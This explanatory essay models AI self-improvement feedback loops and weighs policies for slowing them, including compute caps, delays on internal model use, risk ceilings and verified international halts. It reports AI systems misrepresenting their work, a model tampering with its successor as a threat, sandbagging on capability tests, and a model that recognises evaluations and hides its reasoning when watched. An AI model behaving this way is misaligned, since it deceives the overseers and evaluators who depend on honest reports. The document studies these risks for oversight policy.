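# Can AI's feedback loops be slowed or overseen? Political, economic and technical barriers

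## The feedback loops and the points at which they could be interrupted

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their existing models to build the next ones. Training a model uses a large amount of computing power, or compute, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Both depend on extensive research, in which staff write code, test ideas in small training runs and keep the few that produce a better model with the same compute. AI models now do part of that research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan,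 Winter and colleagues (2026), who collect these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that the same systems sometimes disobey instructions, misrepresent their work or fail at tasks.

A feedback loop forms when the output of a process becomes an input to the same process. Most technologies have one; engineers design computer chips on computers, for example. The concern about AI is that its loop could become strong enough to sustain itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made an empirical case that such feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of research. Whether anyone could slow the loop or oversee it better depends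 a good deal on what it consists of and how close it is to running without outside help.

### The core loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of the feedback loops. It presents AI progress as a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, with each arrow running from one quantity to another that it helps produce. The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By one measure the paper cites, the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

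In the core feedback loop, better algorithms get a more capable model out of the same chips, and that model then helps find further algorithmic improvements by doing more of the research or doing it better. Those improvements add to algorithmic efficiency, and the cycle repeats. People and compute feed into the loop from outside.

Each arrow has a strength, which economists express as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% rise in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.3%. An initial 1% rise then comes back as 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities because each arrow multiplies the change it receives from the one before. A single weak arrow therefore weakens the whole loop,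 and an arrow of zero strength breaks it.

Efficiency also directly affects its own improvement, usually by slowing it, because researchers find the easy gains first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has therefore required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues account for this slowing by scaling the product so that the threshold is 1. Below 1, each gain provides less help than the next one requires, and growth tails off unless somebody keeps adding people or compute. Above 1, progress speeds up even if nobody adds researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

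AI can progress quickly even when the loop strength is below 1. Developers have increased the compute used for training four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and such growth can drive rapid progress with hardly any feedback. Progress would continue without these increases if the loop strength were above 1, but below 1 it depends on them.

### Money, rivals and oversight

In the economic feedback loop, more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy chips and data for still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can describe a whole economy or a single company, and that it is already happening at the company level. In their extended model, the strengths of the core and economic loops add up, so the two together can pass the threshold even when the core loop alone would not. They leave the economic loop out of their numerical estimate, mainly for simplicity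 and because the larger economic loops run more slowly. Chan and colleagues explain that a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Two further loops lie outside that model, and both matter for anyone who wants to intervene.

One feedback loop runs between rival developers. When one speeds up, its competitors have reason to spend more and to hand more of their research to AI, which gives the first developer reason to speed up again. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models part of this loop mathematically, separating the extra effort that competition prompts from the gains that leak between competitors through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. In its simplest model, extra effort makes everyone faster but doesn't move the loop across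 the threshold at which progress accelerates on its own. Leakage can move it across. For example, if two developers' internal loops each return 0.8 of any gain, and each developer also passes 0.3 to the other, together they return 1.1, and the pair accelerates although neither would alone. (These figures are invented, and Burtsev describes his own as illustrative.) The paper fixes the level of competitive effort in advance for each scenario, so the claim that rivals keep speeding up in response to each other rests on argument, not on the model.

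The other loop concerns oversight, the ability of people inside or outside a developer to see what its systems and staff do, and to step in. As AI does more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice faults and, in time, lose some of the expertise needed to recognise them. Chan and colleagues warn that a model with unwanted goals could then tamper with the development of its successor. A fault that nobody catches goes into the next model, which does a larger share of the research than its predecessor did. AI can also speed up safety research, but Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight of AI by AI as an unsolved problem. Nobody has produced estimates for this loop comparable to those for the core loop.

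### How strong is the core loop now?

For the core loop the condition for self-sustaining acceleration comes down to three terms:

*return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1*

The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.

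The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 estimate found that efficiency triples every year. Staff at the leading developers and the stock of AI chips have each also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

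The estimate of how much capability rises with efficiency comes from the historical relation between compute and ECI scores, on the assumption that better algorithms help in the same way as more chips. The slope is about 6.5 on a natural-log scale, so doubling either efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 points.

There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, it would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

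The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) of Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their productivity about fourfold. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. A fourfold rise spread evenly over those 16 points is about 9% a point, or 0.087 in logarithmic terms. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or roughly 0.56. A strength of 1 would have required nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

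The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It is self-reported, and people judge their own speed badly. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported their own gains as 1.4 to 2 times. More importantly, the figure covers only labour, and research also requires compute for experiments. By one estimate, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

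A second way to estimate the middle term, which they describe but do not carry out, also suggests a low value. If a developer spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers indicates how much those researchers add at the margin. Multiplying that share by how far one ECI point substitutes for running more copies of the model, which older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3, gives the extra research effort per point. The result can reach 15% only if the developer spends at least half its research budget on inference. No developer publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that it is still low, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

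The main weakness of the calculation is that it averages over a period in which everything was changing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the strength over those 8 would be about 1.13.

### The return to research, and why the verdict is fragile

The assumption that the return to research equals 1 matters as much as the productivity survey, and published estimates differ widely. Chan and colleagues cite central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three branches of AI research. Using 1.9 instead of 1 raises the loop's strength from 0.56 to 1.07, just above the threshold.

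Both papers define the return by the same formula, the responsiveness of discovery to research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find, but they count different things as effort. Cunningham and colleagues add up labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues count only labour, with compute roughly constant, and ask what happens once AI has taken over all of the research. The 1.9 figure can therefore be used to test how sensitive the calculation is, but not as a like-for-like correction.

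The number's origin is another reason to treat it with caution. It comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, who used counts of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Together, the credible intervals span 0.38 to 3.2. In an appendix, they also tried a measure closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues, based on OpenAI's staff and compute. The growth rates listed there imply a return of about 0.96. They add that if AI multiplies the labour while compute for experiments stays fixed, one plausible formula divides all their estimates by three, putting every one below 1.

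The table shows the loop strength for three returns and three sizes of productivity gain. In every case, the gain is spread over 16 points and the response is 6.5.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Return of 1 | Return of 1.2 | Return of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic staff, self-reported) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| 2 times (upper end of METR's survey) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 times (lower end of METR's survey) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

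Only one cell passes, and it combines the most generous value on each side. This somewhat supports the view that the core loop has not been self-sustaining over the past two years, but the support is weaker than it looks. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency run up to tenfold a year when they cover all of model development, and a tenfold rate would by itself put the return at about 2.1. However, developers' growing use of AI in research is also an input, and counting it in full would lower the return.

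Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly borderline result by a different method. He divides AI's contribution to research into capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of inference compute. Acceleration needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more work. In his model, the returns on capability and efficiency must each exceed 1 for research to accelerate. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that as a probability, since he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.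 His model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would count against acceleration. His finding that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome seems more robust.

It matters a great deal which side of the threshold we are on. Chan and colleagues calculate that with full automation, returns at the average of the published estimates and no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. That looks right, but the margin of error is wide, so a sensible intervention has to be worth making whether the true figure is 0.5 or 1.1.

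The figure will also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts," in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at until the other parts limit progress. Software that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as good. In one METR experiment, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model quickly found easy improvements, then ran out of them at a cost in the low thousands of dollars per run, while human effort continued to produce gains. Progress may also accelerate only on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improve much less.

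### Four ways to intervene

Seen as a set of loops, the system offers four kinds of handle.

The bluntest way to interrupt a feedback loop is to remove an input (chips, electricity, data or skilled staff). How much this achieves depends on the loop strength. If it is below 1, progress will slow by itself once the inputs stop growing. If it is above 1, progress will keep accelerating even with inputs frozen at today's level, and only a cut that also weakens the feedback would stop it. Cutting compute for experiments could both remove an input and weaken the feedback, because AI researchers who cannot test their ideas contribute less. How much less is uncertain. An illustrative formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* implies that even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress by no more than about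 30-fold, which is still a high limit.

Another approach is to weaken a link. A rule could limit how much research a developer hands over to AI, or require people to review AI-made changes before they go into a new model. Burtsev uses "operational closure" for the fraction of AI's potential contribution that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model. Since the loop's strength is the product of its links, cutting any link by a third cuts the total by a third. That would lower a strength of 1.07 to 0.71, which is below 1, but a strength of 2 only to 1.33, so the same rule is more effective if it comes early.

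A government or a developer can also add a delay, such as a period of testing before the developer may use a new model in its own research. Many proposals for pacing, the deliberate postponement of AI above a given capability, work this way. In Burtsev's model, a delay never turns a self-amplifying loop into a fading one, but it does limit the loop's speed, which is valuable only if somebody uses the extra time. However much effort a developer adds, gains cannot compound faster than the length of the cycle allows. If each cycle turns one unit of gain into 1.5 and takes six months, the gains double about every ten months at best. If the cycle takes a year, they double about every twenty months at best.

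The remaining option is to strengthen a braking loop, in which growth triggers its own restraint. For example, a company could be required to report how much of its research AI does and to host an outside assessor, with an agreed power to suspend research jobs if the assessor finds that staff no longer understand what the systems are doing. Chan and colleagues propose several parts of such an arrangement. This kind of brake tightens as the danger grows and imposes little burden while nothing is wrong. But it has to respond faster than the loop it restrains, and oversight tends to fall behind as AI takes over the research, which weakens the brake.

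In practice, policies tend to combine these approaches. A compulsory evaluation before internal deployment (a developer's use of a model in its own work) adds a delay and improves oversight. It also weakens a link in the loop if some models fail.

### Three tests of tractability

Whether an intervention is tractable is a separate question from whether it is desirable. To be tractable, it must first be something that a company, a legislature or a group of states would adopt, given the burden on them and what their rivals might do. Second, it must be enforceable, meaning that somebody would notice a breach and be able to stop it. Third, it must still work after developers have adjusted to it.

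Whether a measure can be adopted and enforced is a separate question from whether it would slow the loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Adoption and enforcement were plainly possible there, but the effect on the loop is unknown. A developer that loses one site may find another, and few of the objectors were probably trying to slow algorithmic progress. A cap on the share of research that AI may do would act directly on the link that has probably strengthened most, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector would have to know who or what had done each piece of work inside a private company, and the present figures come from the developers themselves, who each count differently.

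## The case for slowing development by national rules

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier of AI, as the newsletter writer Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States could therefore slow most of that work by changing its own rules, without waiting for a treaty.

AI companies have a reason to want a national rule, even if they could in principle slow down by themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so nobody wants to go first. A law would bind all of them at the same time. Users could keep using existing models while work on stronger ones stopped.

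Slowing AI development is worthwhile only if someone can use the extra time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models do show such faults. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would use the time to improve internal controls, alignment (making models reliably pursue the goals people intend), methods for seeing what happens inside a model, and testing. Some outside evidence also suggests that the core loop is already speeding up development. In November 2026 METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice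 as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This doesn't establish whether the loop strength is above 1, but it does make waiting to act riskier.

The most detailed proposal for national rules is *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It responds to an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked for the tools to pace AI. The proposal offers four options and suggests adopting them roughly in order of difficulty, with a choice between the second and the third. It claims that the US government could require companies to slow down today with little setup time, though some options may need Congress to act. The group spent less than a week on the proposal and calls it tentative, so the details matter less than whether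 the basic mechanisms would work.

### Moving compute out of research

The simplest option is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those a company keeps for its own use. The government could enforce it by letting companies use their compute only for inference for outside customers and requiring any other chips to stand idle. This would rule out training runs and research experiments, cutting off the compute that the core loop needs. The economic loop would continue, since the companies would still earn money and could still buy chips.

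An inspector would mainly have to establish whether a given computation really served an outside customer. AI Futures Project thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. It would prefer government or independent auditors who work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee.

The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to sell inference to a friendly company that acts as a front. The company would use it to generate training data, or to have a model attempt thousands of tasks and grade the attempts, and then sell the results back. A developer could also train later models on the logs of ordinary customers' conversations. The proposal is to ban developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on anything saved from external use, and to have the same auditors check both.

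The proposal acknowledges two remaining gaps. Companies could stockpile data for later, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Neither would allow a frontier training run during the halt, but both would speed up the restart, as would any chips bought in the meantime.

A halt of this kind also stops safety experiments, even though those experiments are much of the reason for wanting a halt. Exempting them would require a regulator to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the halt as a stopgap until a rule that permits some training is ready.

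Its second option would reserve at least 70% of the compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that the company publishes or for outside nonprofits that do such research. That would leave at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

The publication requirement is meant to spare the regulator from judging which research counts as safety work, because it would probably judge wrongly. Most research on AI serves both safety and capability. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. The company also knows far more about its own experiments than an official does, and would have every reason to call them safety research. So the auditors would mostly check whether the company had published the work. A company that used this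 compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

If researchers have to publish all their code, though, the company won't let them work with its best models and methods, and their safety research becomes less relevant to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, a share low enough that little would be lost even if all of it went to capability research. Companies would publish all results and nearly all code, with exceptions agreed beforehand, such as for a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would have to make sure that any capability gains were published. The share would rise to 25% only once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research and little else. Alternatively, auditors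 could judge directly whether the work is safety research and estimate what the company would gain by using its findings in new models. This would keep the findings private but bring back the difficulty of making that judgement.

I find the incentive argument persuasive, but it assumes that a shared gain is harmless. Publication would remove one company's advantage over another, but not the gain. It would also maximise the leakage that, in Burtsev's model, can push competitors over the threshold together, and Chinese developers could read the papers too. To model the policy, the AI Futures Project assumed that the safety compute would help capability as much as an extra 5% of total compute, which brings the effective share to 10%. If half of the safety compute were as useful as capability compute, the effective share would be 17.5%, more than three times the figure in the rule.

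A limit set as a fixed percentage of compute also weakens as total compute grows. Suppose a company had been spending half its compute on capability research (an invented figure). The rule would cut that tenfold. But if the company's compute grew threefold a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has, its research compute would return to the old amount in about two years.

The percentages would therefore need regular adjustment, so under the proposal the government would measure the capability of companies' internal models, using something like the ECI and some private tests. Companies might respond by training their models to do badly on those tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train a model further on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and use AI systems to search the company's research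 records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. This expectation is reasonable but has not yet been confirmed.

### Holding back the newest models

The third option acts on a different link, from more capable AI to faster research. Companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell stronger models in the meantime.

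Because the rule sets a fixed delay, it restricts developers more when progress is fast. In a hypothetical example, if models gain 12 points a year on some index, a nine-month-old model is 9 points behind the newest one. If they gain 24 points a year, it is 18 points behind. AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a rule that they would expect to change little. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or tamper with its successor. The public would probably get to use each model before the developer's own researchers could, which reverses the usual order and gives everyone else some warning.

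The nine-month rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later than a fixed division of compute would. The AI Futures Project thinks the later stages carry more of the risk, and that extra time is more useful then because stronger AI can help with safety research. If so, the nine-month rule looks better than a fixed division.

This rule is harder to police, however. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research or as help with it. The AI Futures Project calls this "doable with some iteration." Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be desirable, but companies could use them to hide banned work, so the project would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Another solution is to confine AI-assisted safety research to a pool of compute whose results the company has to publish,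 as in the second option. Neither solution deals fully with informal use. An engineer could use a phone to ask a rival's newest public model about a bug in a training program. The rule forbids that, but an auditor inside the company would be unlikely to see it. Large-scale automated research matters more, and would be much easier to spot because it needs a lot of inference.

Amodei now wants a shorter version of the same rule written into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation, beginning with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access). The fourth principle is a "speed limit," meant to prevent models from building their successors without any human intervention or understanding. For a set period after its development, a frontier model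 with "significantly greater capabilities" than before could not be used to improve future models' capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposed length as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially," which a qualified agency could extend substantially. No government has adopted this limit.

Anthropic has promised much less. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work immediately, and it calls the wait an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, for which the waits would total 84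 days.

Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, views the proposal more favourably. He regards even 14 days as useful practice and 60 to 90 days as a good first step, though his group's modelling suggests that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. He got that figure by generously assuming that the wait applied to every small improvement. The proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by advancing in steps that each fall just short of "significant." To prevent this, a law would have to compare each new model with the last one that was subject to the full wait.

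### Permission that depends on safety

All of these rules slow a company down whether or not its work is dangerous. Under the fourth option, the government would instead set a maximum level of risk and let a company do as it liked below it. A company that came too close to the limit would have to choose what to change, so the rule can affect any link in the loop. The company might keep a suspect model out of its research, pay for closer monitoring, or use a less efficient design that people can understand better. If it had good evidence that its next model was safe, it could go ahead at full speed.

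Several independent assessors, each with employee-level access, would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would then take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The risk has to be estimated in advance because nobody can learn from a disaster that ends human control.

AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with a figure of about 1% a month. It supposes that at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that with the limit in force, the United States could lower that chance to around 40% and still stay ahead of China. Dividing that 40% among three companies gives roughly 1% each per month. This works for 18 months, since 54 company-months at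 1% come to about 42% if the risks are independent. But the rule is meant to lengthen the period. If it stretched to 30 months, the same 1% would add up to about 60%, and the limit would have to fall below 0.6% to hold the total at 40%.

None of the inputs is a measurement. The proposal describes its risk threshold of 1% a month as enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project still suspects that companies would find the 1% threshold extremely hard to meet, because they would need plans ready for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected.

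This option is the most open to manipulation because it depends on experts' opinions. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and a friendly one could ignore the problems they found. The AI Futures Project admits all of this and has only partial answers, such as using several assessors. Assessing risk month by month also does nothing to reward research that will pay off only in several years. A division of compute is cruder, but everyone faces the same percentages, and a breach is easier to prove.

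Amodei's preferred method is similar. His September essay proposed checkpoints. In NDTV Profit's summary, once a model reaches a defined level of capability, its developer would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had earlier proposed that developers pause whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei also considered limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI, but thought companies could get around those more easily than around tests of behaviour.

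In November he made the checkpoints his fifth principle. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes them as capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of any model unless its safety and security improve to match. The government could stop internal training and use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. He presents this as an alternative to a halt, which he still considers "both infeasible and undesirable."

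Recent experience suggests that behaviour is not harder to fake than compute use. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. One argument for a checkpoint with legal force is that it would have required a decision at that point, but the decision would have rested on tests that the model could recognise. The blogger thezvi doubts, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game.

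The AI Futures Project has changed its advice. In August it called a well-run limit on risk the ideal system. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute to Amodei's thresholds, and the group had argued in a post that pacing development by safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough) is the wrong method for now. I think the later view is right for a government that wants to act soon, because assessors can already count chips but nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

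### Would China overtake?

The main objection to the United States slowing down alone is that China would carry on and take the lead. Whether this is right depends on how far ahead the United States is and how much of China's speed comes from American work.

The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at about four to eight months. Parekh reports a similar judgement from Amodei, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project introduces its own with "it seems like" and cites no data, and Amodei runs a company in the industry he is describing. The gap in released models could in principle be measured by counting the months between the first American model to reach a given ECI score and the first Chinese model to do so. That would miss unreleased models, and it would understate the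 gap if Chinese developers had tuned their models to the public tests.

The more important estimate is how long China would take to catch up if America stopped. The AI Futures Project guesses about a year, because much of China's progress comes from American discoveries and from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This is a judgement about a situation that has never arisen. It implies that China would cover four to eight months' worth of American progress in twelve months, which is between a third and two-thirds of the recent American pace.

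I think Chinese developers would probably draw level in less than a year under a halt, though a year is a more plausible estimate for pulling clearly ahead. American companies would go on selling their existing models, and the first option would devote every chip to doing so. Chinese developers could keep distilling from those models until they caught up with them. They would need to rely on their own research only to match the Americans' unreleased models and methods, and then to go beyond them. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, particularly if China had to push the frontier forward itself. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models may soon provide some evidence. If Chinese progress slows while American companies withhold their best work, the argument that China relies on copying will look stronger.

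Slowing down uses up a lead less quickly than stopping does. Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and China moves at half their old pace. China would catch up in one year if the American companies stopped, and in two years if they continued at a quarter of their old pace.

The United States could also try to make its lead last. NDTV Profit lists Amodei's measures, including tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign state, so if one of them races to build a very powerful model, China may steal it. The AI Futures Project argues that if companies used the time gained to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it matters most.

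It adds that the policy is reversible, since the United States could lift the restrictions if China seemed about to overtake it. But companies would need time to restart large training runs, and the government would have to notice China's progress early enough, including any that China had hidden. China might instead adopt similar rules for its own safety, though the first public signs were poor. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development."

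If China does carry on, national rules can delay development by perhaps a year, and a government has to decide when to use that year. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. In August, its members disagreed about whether to start immediately. Waiting saves the year for the more dangerous period, but a government that waits may change its mind or argue about whether the moment has come until it has passed. All the members favoured immediate trials, especially of a 5 to 20% share for published safety research, so that auditors and companies could learn how to make the rules work.

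By December, Lifland was recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, largely to gain time for negotiations and to show China that the United States was serious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

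## The case for an internationally verified halt

The case for an international agreement is that safety work may need much more time than the year or so that American rules alone might provide. If the United States and China both stopped training more capable models, neither would fall behind the other by waiting, so the halt could last as long as the work required.

Each country would also need a way to verify that the other is keeping its side of the agreement. Amodei told the World Economic Forum that he wished the world had five to ten years, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down (quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*).

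### When restraint is stable

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A player gains a benefit of 1 if it starts and nothing if only the other player does. Each project also causes an expected damage of r to each player, so two projects cause each player 2r if the risks add up.

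The table applies this to the United States and China, with r at 3/4. Each cell gives the American payoff first.

| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **US races** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **US holds back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever China does, the United States does 1/4 better by racing. It gets −1/2 instead of −3/4 if China races, and 1/4 instead of 0 if China holds back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get −1/2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises for any r between 1/2 and 1. If r is below 1/2, both countries gain from the race and have no reason to negotiate. If r is above 1, racing does a country more harm than good whatever its rival does, so each would hold back without a treaty.

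The risks might not add up, however. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody yet knows which. A second project would then add no danger. With r at 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **US races** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **US holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Here each country's best choice depends on the other's. If China holds back, the United States does best to hold back too. If China races, the danger exists anyway, so the United States may as well race too and get the benefits. Both outcomes are stable because neither country gains by changing course alone. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone, but once one of them does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks people end up in the bad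 outcome mainly out of habit, because they have pushed ahead safely with weaker AI for years. He suspects the right model lies somewhere between the two versions.

His analysis leaves out secret cheating, but the second table can easily be extended to include it. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China secretly racing. Holding back gives the United States an expected payoff of −p × r, while racing gives it 1 − r whether or not China races. Holding back is therefore better only if p is below 1 − 1/r. With r at 3/2, the United States would abandon the agreement once it thought the chance of cheating was above one in three. With r at 3, it would tolerate a chance of up to two in three, and with r at 1.1, only about one in eleven. A government can therefore accept imperfect verification if it thinks the technology is extremely dangerous, but needs near certainty if it thinks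 the dangers only slightly outweigh the benefits.

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification has to deter cheating as well as reassure. Suppose each country starts racing if it catches the other cheating. With r at 3/4, cheating then yields 1/4 if undetected and −1/2 if detected, so a country expects to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. But detection has to come early enough for the other country to respond. If inspectors find a secret project only after it has produced a decisive lead, the threat of a renewed race is a weak deterrent.

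These requirements are modest, which helps the case for an agreement. But nobody knows r, and each government will act on its own estimate. If Washington estimates r at 3/2 and Beijing at 1/4, better verification won't produce an agreement.

### A pause built into the chips

The most ambitious design would change the hardware so that breaking the agreement takes years. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus.

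Most AI chips today can both train models and run them. Under the plan, factories would stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead. These can run models but restrict the extra operations that training needs to work backwards from a model's errors and adjust its weights. Holliday says that even a large number of inference-only chips would be of no practical use for training a new model, and that designers could make them run only models that had met safety standards.

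Meanwhile, the two countries would find and register nearly all existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them. They would retire these old chips as the new ones arrived. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), this would also reduce the danger of a sudden sprint when the halt ends, which the AI Futures Project has warned idle compute could cause.

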